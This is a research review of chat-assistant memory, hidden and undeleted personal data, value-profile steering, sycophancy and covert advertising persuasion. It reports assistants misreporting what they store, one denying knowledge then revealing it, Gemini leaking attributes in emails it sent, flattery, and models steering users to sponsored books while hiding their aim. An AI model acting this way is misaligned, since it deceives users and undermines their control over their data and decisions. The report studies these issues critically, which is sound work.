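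The test of the rewording was small, covering about 36 questions. GPT-4o compared each original with its reworded version and decided which revealed less about the user. It picked the reworded version in 94% of cases for the trained model and 100% for the model that had only seen examples. The researchers judged that the answers remained useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively. A rewording could pass this test by revealing only slightly less than the original, and someone who asks every week about quitting cannabis still reveals a good deal.

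The researchers had also selected questions that led ChatGPT to save something straight away, so that they didn't have to replay long conversations. These questions probably depend less on context than most requests for advice. The tool suits questions that have the same answer for everyone. If the woman asked what people should consider before taking a job abroad, she would reveal less about herself, but she would get the general list of pros and cons that personalisation is supposed to improve on.

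### Comparing visible memory with what assistants can recall

Jarin and colleagues examined whether the memory users can see includes everything an assistant has stored about them. In June and July 2026 they tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes, including a birthplace, a religion, an income, illnesses and a voting history. The details were plausible but unusual, so an assistant that named one had probably stored it rather than guessed it. The researchers scripted chats that included these details in ordinary requests, such as help with an email or a budget, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

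Next, the researchers deleted the chat histories but left the rest of the memory in place. They read the visible memory, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each attribute by name. They found this many of the 83 attributes:

| Assistant | In visible memory | General question | Targeted questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
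| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

On average, targeted questions recovered 35 of the attributes and visible memory showed 17, a gap of about 21 percentage points. The gap varied widely between assistants. Gemini and Copilot showed the user nothing, and ChatGPT's list omitted about half of what it had stored. Claude's visible memory contained as many attributes as the targeted questions recovered, but not all the same ones, and five of the 26 it had stored appeared only in its answers.

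Asking an assistant what it remembers does not reliably produce a complete list. OpenAI suggests that users ask ChatGPT this, but in the audit the general question revealed fewer than half as many attributes as targeted questions did. Users can ask targeted questions too, but only about things they already suspect the assistant has stored. The wording can also affect the answer. In one case, Copilot denied knowing the user's date of birth when the researchers asked directly, but revealed it when they asked more manipulatively. The totals in the table are therefore minimums.

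Slow deletion may explain part of the gap. Jarin and colleagues attribute what the assistants recalled to hidden memory, because the researchers had deleted the chats. But if a company takes days or weeks to delete chats completely, an assistant might still have been drawing on them. This makes little difference to the user, since in both cases the assistant has information that the settings don't show. But the remedy for hidden memory would be to display more of it, while the remedy for slow deletion would be to delete chats faster.

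The method is hard to apply to values. The 83 attributes include religion, political orientation and some personality traits, but no values in Schwartz's sense. An assistant that names an invented person's unusual birthplace must have stored it, but one that tells the woman she values tradition may have stored that judgement months ago or just inferred it from a note about her mother. An auditor who can only ask questions can't tell which.

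### What remains after deletion

In the last part of the audit, the researchers deleted both the chats and the memory entries, waited 48 hours, and asked again. This time they measured the share of answers that revealed each attribute. These figures are lower than those in the previous table, where an attribute counted as revealed if even one answer revealed it.

| Assistant | Direct questions, chats deleted | Direct questions, everything deleted | Mean of all tests, everything deleted |
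|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The middle columns cover accounts built from ordinary chats. The means also include manipulative questions and a second set of accounts. The researchers used this second set to show that text pasted into a chat can make some assistants store details the user never meant to save.

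Deletion worked well for Claude and Gemini and poorly for ChatGPT. After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed some details too specific to be lucky guesses, including a bowel disease, a work visa and an estrangement from the user's parents. Replika still revealed information about self-harm. Deleting Copilot's memory entries made almost no difference in the accounts built from ordinary chats, but in the other accounts only about 2% of its answers revealed anything afterwards. With two invented people per condition, one deletion that failed for a technical reason could produce this difference. The ranking of the assistants is therefore less certain than the finding that deletion often fails.

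A language model, GPT-4.1, decided which answers counted as revealing, and it agreed with human judges on 99% of a sample of 500. Its 1% error rate is larger than Claude's 0.6% rate of revealing answers to direct questions, so Claude's result is hard to distinguish from zero. For ChatGPT and Replika, the judge's errors are too small to matter.

Timing is a more serious problem. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. When users stop ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from those chats for deletion within 30 days. A test after 48 hours therefore can't distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. Repeating the questions after five weeks would have settled this. Gemini's figures have a different limitation, because the option to delete all its memories was unavailable during the audit and the researchers had to delete the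 account's activity instead.

Low figures can also be misleading, since an assistant that reveals nothing may have deleted the information or may only be declining to repeat it. Gemini's responses cited privacy or safety rules more often than the other assistants' did. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require functional deletion, meaning that deleted information neither appears in later outputs nor affects them. Their test checks only whether the information appears. If the woman deleted everything about her mother and ChatGPT's advice still favoured staying because of it, without giving the reason, the audit's questions would not have detected the influence.

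Stored information can also reach other people. In one experiment, researchers gave Gemini access to email and prompted it to write and send messages. Of the 83 attributes, 59 appeared in at least one email although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation, and 31.9% of the attempts leaked the attribute that the researchers were testing for. The emails revealed a home address, relatives' names and an immigration status, but official identifiers mostly stayed private. The researchers used manipulative prompts and tested only Gemini, because the other four assistants didn't send emails on their own. The experiment therefore shows that such leaks are possible but gives little evidence of how often they happen. The risk grows as people let assistants handle their correspondence. For example, a message about a meeting could reveal the woman's plans to her employer.

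### The controls available now

Companies have changed their controls considerably since the audit. The main features for personal accounts are now these:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On | On | On |
| What users can view | An overview, or an older-style list of saved entries | Memory by topic | A summary by category |
| How they correct it | Type a correction or highlight the text | Describe the change to a topic | Edit details directly |
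| How they delete it | Separately in each place that holds it | By topic | By detail, with chats deleted separately |
| Latest major change | June 2026, as the audit began | August 2026, after the audit | November 2026, after the audit |

ChatGPT's controls are extensive but scattered. To remove her Sunday visits completely, the woman would have to delete the saved entry, the item in the summary, and every chat (including archived ones) and file that mentions the visits. She would also have to disconnect her email if the visits come up there. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted entries for another 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" button is quicker, but it only reduces future references and leaves the source in place. A user who presses it and never sees the subject again could easily believe that the information is gone.

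Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT can build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. A temporary chat doesn't create memories, but ChatGPT can still use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Even when memory is off, OpenAI may make limited use of context in rare, high-risk safety situations.

OpenAI introduced the new summary for paying users in June and promised it to free users over the following weeks, while Jarin and colleagues were testing free accounts. ChatGPT may therefore have been changing during the audit, and the results may not describe the present system. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that the new summary is incomplete, so by design users still can't see everything ChatGPT remembers.

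Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March 2026, as Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* notes, and changed it substantially on 25 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that users can now view everything Claude remembers by topic and edit or delete any of it. By default, Claude no longer stores information about sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religion or political beliefs. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that users who allow this get a notice each time Claude saves such information. Even with the setting on, Claude doesn't store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

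This is the most cautious of the three defaults. An assistant that doesn't store a user's religion has less evidence for its value profile of how much the user values tradition, which the AI in the study by Yun and colleagues already underrated. The default also doesn't remove the subject from old conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can still have Claude search those conversations.

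Gemini has changed the most since the audit, when it showed users none of what it had stored. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a new page that sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as background, relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or remove details and look up earlier changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the United States who use Gemini in English, although Keverenge found that it also worked in a browser with a free account abroad. Users can't tell from the page whether it lists everything Gemini has stored. Repeating the audit's targeted questions would show how much more of the stored information they can now see.

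Jarin and colleagues found that Copilot's memory was on by default in mid-2026. Users could delete all memories in the personalisation settings, but had to delete their chat history separately in their account's privacy settings. Meta's assistant had long-term memory in early 2026, but Meta removed the feature during the study, so the researchers excluded the assistant.

People who switch assistants can take their stored memory with them. Google's *Make the switch* describes how Gemini gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then writes a summary of their preferences, relationships and background for them to paste into Gemini. Users can also import whole chat histories. They can at least read and correct the summary before transferring it. But the summary answers a general question, the kind that revealed the least in the audit, and any mistaken inference the user overlooks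 becomes a stated fact in the new assistant's memory. The old assistant keeps its own copy until the user deletes that too.

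## How a value profile shapes answers and can influence the user

When a system uses a value profile to answer a question, it has to choose which values to act on, because the profile covers 19 values and most questions involve only a few of them. The system in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) makes this choice with a single multiplication. Companies publish little about the equivalent step in their own assistants, which may work differently.

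### Choosing the values that steer an answer

A language model first reads the question and gives each value a relevance of 1 if the value is central, 0.5 if the question only touches on it, and 0 otherwise. The system then calculates a score for each value:

s = u × r

Here u is the user's priority (her centred PVQ-RR score) and r is the relevance. The two values with the highest scores become the targets. If no value is relevant, as in a purely factual question, the system does not change the answer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only two targets because adding more tended to weaken the effect of each and make the text less coherent.

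A value that the user ranks below her own average has a negative priority. If the question involves such a value, the system can add it to a list of up to two lower-priority values, which the model should rank beneath the targets.

The system can steer the answer in three ways. Prompting adds background instructions to the user's question. These define the targets and the lower-priority values, and tell the model to make its recommendation fit these priorities without naming any of the values in its answer. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes internally while it produces text. To find a direction for each value, Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the model on pairs of short answers, only one of which expressed the value, and used the differences in these numbers. Adding the directions for both targets pushes the text towards those values. Finally, the system can use a trained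 adapter for each value, which is a small set of extra weights.

### How one wrong entry changes the advice

Suppose an assistant used this method to advise the woman considering a job abroad. In this invented profile, unlike the earlier one, independence ranks below her average:

| Value | Priority (u) | Relevance (r) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for family | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
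| Achievement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Independence | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

Family and tradition become the top priorities. Tradition is only partly relevant, but she ranks it so highly that it still places above achievement. Independence goes on the list of lower priorities. The assistant might advise her to turn the job down because phone calls can't replace Sundays and holidays with her mother, and it might barely mention the freedom she would gain.

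Now suppose that the profile has her achievement score wrong. It should be 0.9, and every other entry stays the same. The assistant should then have targeted achievement and family, and dropped tradition. It might have told her to take the job and negotiate flights home.

A smaller error would have been enough, since achievement overtakes tradition at any score above 0.6. If one of a value's three questionnaire items is rated a point too low, the centred score falls by about 0.32, so the true score behind a recorded 0.5 could be 0.82. The AI in the study by Yun and colleagues often made errors of this size.

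The woman would have no way to notice the mistake, because both answers are sensible and mention her mother, and the instructions forbid the model to name the values behind its recommendation. She would also never see the other answer. A product could show her the two targets and the values it had played down, but the method does not require this.

### How closely the answers followed the profiles

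Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible from questionnaires completed by a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans. They also had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, and used most of them to develop the steering methods. The final test paired 132 unused scenarios with all 152 profiles, which gave 20,064 answers for each personalised method. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking of values with the person's own. A language model also rated each answer's logic from 1 to 5.

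| What the model received | Rank correlation with the profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values plus activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values plus trained adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details added almost nothing, which favours value profiles over stereotypes. Selecting a few values worked better than supplying all of them, and most of this advantage seems to come from telling the model what to play down. In a smaller test, removing the list of lower-priority values reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile. Users are unlikely to notice this part of the steering because it mostly affects what the answer leaves out or treats briefly.

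Human readers found the steering hard to see. In a separate check, 51 people rated on a six-point scale how strongly answers expressed particular values. The target values averaged 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in answers steered by prompting. Prompting was the mildest of the three methods, so stronger steering might be easier to spot. The small difference also means that changing a target value won't always reverse the advice, as it did in the invented example.

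Prompting needs no access to a model's weights, so any company that builds a product on somebody else's model could use it. It also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.35.

With every method, answers fitted people who put power, achievement or wealth first less well than people who put caring or tolerance first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models' cautious, helpful defaults work against the self-interested values. Even if the woman's profile is perfect and correctly rates achievement at 0.9, an assistant might still give achievement too little weight.

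These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the participants filled in the questionnaires themselves, and an assistant would usually have to work from a less accurate profile. The instructions also required a decisive recommendation in two to four sentences, which left the model little room to present the other side. Such questions are a small part of what people ask. In 10,000 opening messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice, of which 23 involved a clear conflict of values. Even this small share amounts to a great many decisions across all users.

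### When a neutral conversation changes the user's priorities

A conversation can also influence the user's values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults, who each advised three strangers with real dilemmas taken from Reddit. One dilemma, like the woman's, involved a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked the city where they lived. After writing each piece of advice, participants completed a different third of the PVQ-RR.

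The 200 participants wrote their first piece of advice without AI. Before writing the second, 150 of them discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. Everyone wrote the third piece without AI.

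Rahman and colleagues measured personal focus, which is the weight a person gives to openness and self-enhancement minus the weight given to conservation and concern for others. It rose 0.31 to 0.43 points more in people who had chatted with an AI than in people who had read the summary. The standardized effect was small to medium, with d = 0.37 for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT. By the next task, minutes later, the difference had almost disappeared.

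Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift. Participants gave more weight to success and status, but their uncentred scores show no comparable fall in concern for others. They moved in a similar direction from different starting points, and their value rankings did not become more alike.

The comparison with the fixed summary strengthens the design because everyone read AI-written text about the same dilemma. But the chats took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, and some of the effect may come from spending more time on the problem. The researchers also didn't score which option participants recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's advice. A short-lived shift could still matter to someone who makes a decision before it fades. If the woman accepts the job at the end of a chat, she may have signed the contract before her priorities return to normal.

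Participants' opinions of the assistant did not reliably predict how much it had influenced them. Seven ratings, including likeability, intelligence and trust, together explained only 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which is not statistically significant. With a sample of 150, the study could have missed a modest link, but its result does not support the assumption that distrusting an assistant would make users notice its influence.

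The effects of a deliberate attempt to influence people can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot told to change people's moral judgements had effects for two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

### Whether tailoring makes persuasion stronger

Experiments have found that a persuader gains surprisingly little from knowing someone's values. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. In some conversations the model was given personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their party. Others used models trained on such information. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra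 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

Other changes made a larger difference. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own moral outlook, is the strategy closest to tailoring an argument to someone's values. It did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

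Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports the same explanation from two large studies in *Science* and *Nature*: chatbots persuaded people by supplying a lot of information, some of it invented, rather than by tailoring arguments to their personalities. One possible reason is that any conversation already allows some tailoring. If the woman says she is worried about her mother, a model can respond to that worry without a stored profile.

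Some studies do find a benefit from tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and coauthors, with 900 people, in which GPT-4 had personal information about its debate opponent and the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher. This is much weaker evidence for tailoring than it seems, because the comparison was with human debaters, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). The figure therefore combines the benefit of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had without it.

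According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. But Xu, Zhou and Zhao, in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, ran three experiments with 618 people and found that tailoring to personality worked inconsistently, depending on the product or action the message recommended.

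A profile's influence also depends on its accuracy. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Inaccurate profiles therefore give users some accidental protection at present, since a manipulator with a poor profile might do better without it, but this protection will weaken as systems get better at inferring users' values.

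A persuader may not need a good model of its listener. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 was more persuasive than human participants when the people being persuaded held their own real values. But in an earlier, more controlled test, humans had been better at planning what to reveal to a target whose state of mind was hidden.

This evidence doesn't establish how persuasive an accurate value profile would be. Hackenburg and colleagues used opinions and demographic details, not scores on 19 values, and they tested one conversation rather than months of contact. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation. The UK AI Security Institute reports that persuasion worked best in long conversations full of information, and that people may not choose to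 have them outside an experiment. The woman's chats about the job could easily be that long, because she has her own reasons to continue.

### Memory and flattery

An assistant can also mislead someone by agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Several experiments have tested whether stored information makes this worse.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who sent about 90 messages each. They asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations, and used a language model to check whether each answer found any fault with the person asking. Adding a short memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile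 made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

Llama became 25% more agreeable when it had the students' full conversations, but also 15% more agreeable when it had artificial conversations unrelated to the students. Some of the effect may therefore come from having any long conversation in the prompt. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't change significantly in either case. This suggests that memory doesn't have to lead to flattery, although one model is not much evidence.

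The students also rated how far explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Personal context moved the explanations towards a student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred those views. A more accurate profile could therefore make this problem worse, even though it would make the mistake in the worked example less likely.

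Summarising conversations seems to be part of the reason models repeat users' errors. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes tests with artificial conversations in which a user states a misconception. Models with memory systems repeated or deferred to these misconceptions more often than models given the old conversations themselves, and the step that extracts memories made the problem substantially worse. One plausible explanation is that a short summary keeps the user's claim but omits the discussion that cast doubt on it.

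Training a model to express certain values may have a similar side effect. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to express one of 15 traits, such as honesty, curiosity or fairness. The method resembles training an adapter for each value, although these traits are not Schwartz's values. Whichever trait the researchers chose, the models became more validating and expressed more empathy. Related traits also appeared. For example, a model trained for justice talked more about fairness. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test their adapters for flattery, and these results are a good reason to do so.

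Flattery is hard to separate from good personalisation, since both produce answers the user is likely to agree with. *PersistBench* (2026) offers a usable criterion for some questions, which is that a stored belief or trait should not change an answer that should be neutral and factual. The woman's priorities can properly affect whether an assistant recommends the job, but they should not affect what it tells her about the tax rate, the length of the contract or the chance of getting a visa. The criterion is less help with the recommendation itself, where values do belong.

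### Advertising in conversations

Advertising gives a company a reason to use its assistant's information about a user to benefit someone else. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google brought ads to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The test reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

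Conversations contain much of what an advertiser wants to know, including the desires that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's saved entries. An advertiser might learn from a profile without receiving it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) warns that if advertisers bid for places in individual answers, they may gain access to sensitive questions. An advertiser that bid on people who are unhappy at work and close to an ageing parent would learn something about everyone the bid matched.

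An assistant can do much more for an advertiser than display a banner. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a large catalogue. They secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, at random. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models. For each group, the researchers recorded how many people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they could say afterwards which books the system had promoted:

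| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

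Telling the model to persuade caused the large increase, while talking to a model made little difference by itself. Labelling the sponsored books and warning participants in advance reduced the effect by less than six points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the model to hide its intentions made it less persuasive, but hardly anyone could then identify what it was promoting.

The models praised the sponsored books, but their treatment of the other books was more closely linked to what people chose. They described the alternatives flatly or added doubts and warnings. They also connected sponsored books to the participant's interests much more often than they did other books, and participants tended to choose a sponsored book when the models did this more. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics, but they suggest how a profile could help an advertiser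 without a brilliant argument. If a recruiter pays for promotion, the assistant can mention the woman's need for independence whenever it describes the foreign job and find a small problem with every job near her mother.

Advertisers may be able to achieve more than the experiment suggests, since it promoted books at random rather than matching them to each person. But the results may also overstate advertisers' influence, because the choice of a cheap e-book is easier to influence than the choice of where to live, and participants had no reason to check with a friend first.

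When products are easy to compare, users can defend themselves by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* found that this short request defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table puts the alternatives side by side on the same terms, which makes it harder to neglect one of them. It would also help the woman compare salaries and contracts, but it couldn't show how much she values Sundays with her mother.

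### "Weaponized empathy" and ordinary human influence

Yun and colleagues warn about hidden aims of this kind in an apparently caring companion, which they call "weaponized empathy." Such a companion could use its warmth to obtain more information as well as to steer the user. An assistant might tell the woman that it knows how hard it would be to leave her mother, then ask what frightens her most about staying in her present job. Her answer would help it make a stronger case for the recruiter's offer.

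Weaponized empathy is a plausible risk, but it hasn't been observed as a pattern. Its parts exist separately, since models can form a rough profile of users, keep information about them, agree with them more because of it, and promote a product when told to. Personalisation may also make the relationship feel closer. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which users found an AI with access to past conversations more like a friend and less like a tool, although their social and emotional health didn't change. None of the experiments described here combined an accurate value profile, a long relationship and a hidden aim, and then measured the harm to the user.

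An obvious objection is that people influence one another all the time. The woman's mother may want her to stay, a friend who emigrated may want company, and a recruiter may earn a commission, yet none of them needs a licence to discuss the move with her.

Salvi and colleagues' experiment does not refute this reply, because it included no human salespeople. Only 22.3% of the participants whose chatbot was openly trying to persuade them noticed any bias, but a bookseller with a secret commission might have been just as persuasive and hard to catch. We therefore can't conclude from these figures alone that machines deceive better than people.

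The reply is weaker when applied to many users. The woman's friends and relatives disagree with one another, so their influence partly cancels out. The three assistants that Rahman and colleagues tested came from competing companies but still pushed people in nearly the same direction, within about 10 degrees of one another on Schwartz's circle of values. A slight tendency that would hardly matter in one friend could affect many people at once if they all consult similar systems. The shift in the study faded within minutes, so it may have no long-term effect, but asking three different assistants would not have corrected it.

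Accountability is harder to judge. The model has no reputation to lose, as Yun and colleagues point out, but the company that runs it does. When Salvi and colleagues told participants about the promotion, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade. The change among people who had used the search page was small and not statistically significant. Customers seem to resent a chatbot that misleads them, but the company loses their trust only if they find out.

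The comparison with people shows that influence isn't objectionable in itself, since a good friend or a good assistant might talk the woman out of a mistake. Safeguards need to limit influence that uses her profile for an aim she doesn't know about and wouldn't accept.

### Limits on the use of a profile

A purpose limit would restrict a profile to the uses the person has agreed to. The woman might allow it for personal advice but not for shopping, news or anything to do with an employer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method could support such a rule, because it leaves the answer unchanged when every value has a relevance of zero. A system could set every relevance to zero for questions in a forbidden category. Engineers could test the rule by asking the same question with and without the profile and checking whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

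But the categories will overlap. A user's question about flights home is about both shopping and her mother. If the system decides which category applies, a company that profits from a broad reading has an incentive to make it choose one. Asking the user in doubtful cases would be safer, though tiresome if it happened every day.

Yun and colleagues propose separating supportive content from suggestive content and making the system's intentions visible. An assistant could first help the woman set out what she would gain and lose, then offer a recommendation in a clearly separate part. She could read the first part and ignore the second. Separating them would protect her less from selective emphasis than from open advice. The "thinking partner" in Rahman and colleagues' study gave no recommendation but still shifted what people considered important.

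Salvi and colleagues suggest a deeper separation, in which the part of the system that makes recommendations has no commercial objective. Their results support this idea better than they support labels. Putting sponsored books first in a chat had little effect when the descriptions stayed neutral, but instructing the model to be persuasive more than doubled the number of people who chose a sponsored book. A company could therefore show advertisements next to an answer without giving the model that writes the answer any information about who has paid. The company would probably earn less, which is a reason not to rely on companies to do this voluntarily.

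The strictest option is to ban the use of value profiles for persuasion. The main obstacle is defining persuasion, because advice that fits someone's values is likely to persuade them for that reason. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that their method can't fit advice to a user's values without also making it more persuasive, and they suggest safeguards in the finished product, such as telling users when an answer has been tailored to their values. A workable ban could instead prohibit a company from using a profile in any answer from which it, or somebody paying it, stands to gain. Manipulation laws and duties of loyalty, which require a company to put its users' interests first, address the same conflict of interest.

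Such a ban would leave most AI persuasion untouched. If tailoring adds less than half a point to a political conversation that moves opinions by eight or more, a persuader who complies loses little influence. The ban would mainly protect people from having what they confide used against them, though it would matter more if better profiles made tailoring more effective.

Any of these limits would be difficult to enforce from the outside. When models concealed their attempts to promote sponsored books, users still chose those books about two in five times, compared with one in five expected by chance, and a reader of a single conversation would probably have found nothing wrong. Salvi and colleagues therefore call for independent auditors who can examine both the instructions a company gives its model and the answers users receive.

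## How to design disclosure, consent and user control

Yun and colleagues want the extraction of values to be visible, bounded and revocable. A company could claim all three about almost any product, so each property needs a requirement that somebody can check.

A profile is visible only if the user can open a page that shows every stored claim about her values that can affect an answer, along with the evidence for it. The audit by Jarin and colleagues checked this for facts, but values need a different test because an assistant may infer them each time instead of storing them. An engineer at the company could ask the assistant the same hundred questions twice, once normally and once with only the information on the user's page. If the advice differs by more than chance, the page is incomplete. Even a complete page can't show what a model concludes during a conversation and never stores.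 Showing those conclusions would require a dashboard that reads the model's internal activations.

A bounded profile has limits on what subjects it covers, what it is used for, who receives it and how long it is kept. If the woman considering a job abroad has allowed her profile to be used only for personal advice, a search for cheap flights should give the same results as it would without the profile.

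Revocability is the hardest of the three to test because an assistant that doesn't mention a deleted fact may still be acting on it. Testers could hold the same conversations in two new accounts, but mention the Sunday visits to her mother in only one. They would then delete that information, wait out the company's stated deletion period, and ask both accounts for advice about the job. If the deletion worked, nobody should be able to tell from the answers which account once held the information.

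### Notices at three moments

A user can learn about an inference when the system makes it, when the system stores it, or when it affects an answer. Timing matters because much of people's discomfort seems to come from surprise. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, had 18 regular ChatGPT users upload their chat histories to a tool that drew inferences about them and linked each one to the messages behind it. The participants rated their comfort with 215 inferences at an average of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for intrusive ones that people had expected. These averages come from only 23 and 12 inferences and don't prove that an early warning would have helped, but they are a reason to tell people about inferences rather than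 let them find out by accident.

When an assistant makes an inference, its notice should contain the claim, the messages it comes from, and a way to accept or reject it. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the assistant should not use the inference until the user has decided. This gives the user the most control but takes the most attention. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the AI found about 110 topics per person in a month. At ten seconds each, notices for all of them would have taken 18 minutes to read, nearly a tenth of the time participants spent chatting. People would soon have tapped "accept" without reading. An assistant could instead hold new inferences back and ask about each one when it first becomes relevant. The assistant would then ask the woman about tradition when she asks about the job, and she would have a reason to answer carefully.

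Jarin and colleagues propose a short notice when a system stores information, listing the category of information, its purpose, how long the company expects to keep it, and the risks. The notice also needs to cover changes to stored memories. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted to know when a new memory replaced an old one, and some wanted a say when the two conflicted. One line in the chat is enough for most entries, if users can tap it to see the details.

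When a profile affects an answer, the notice should name the values that the assistant gave more weight and those it played down, and offer an answer that doesn't use the profile. Under the advice about the job, it might read: "Tailored to family and tradition, with less weight on independence. Show the general answer." The software has to build this line from the values it selected, because a model that writes the line afterwards may give a plausible reason that didn't affect the answer. These notices would be fairly rare if the profile affected only personal advice, which is a small part of what people ask for. But a notice may not cancel the influence it describes. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning did little to reduce sales of sponsored books. The general answer is probably more useful than the label, since it lets her see what the profile changed.

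### A sample profile entry

A page that says only "You value tradition" gives the user little to check. An entry for the woman could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Tradition |
| Score | +0.47, above her own average |
| Origin | Inferred from her messages, never stated |
| Supporting lines | "Can't do Sunday, I'm at my mum's as always." "Cooking for the holiday again. She'd be so hurt if I didn't." |
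| Date | 3 November 2026 |
| Confidence | Low, from two conversations |
| Permitted uses | Personal advice. Not shopping, news or anything for an employer |
| Expiry | 3 May 2027, unless she confirms it |

The supporting lines are the most useful field because they let her see how the inference could be wrong. She may cook for the holiday because the custom matters to her, or because she can't bear to upset her mother, which Schwartz's theory counts as a different value. The advice depends on the motive. If she is attached to the custom, she needs to be home for the holidays, but if she is afraid of hurting her mother, she may need to talk to her mother first. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues used the evidence to work out whether the system had misread a message or made something up, and then to decide what to do.

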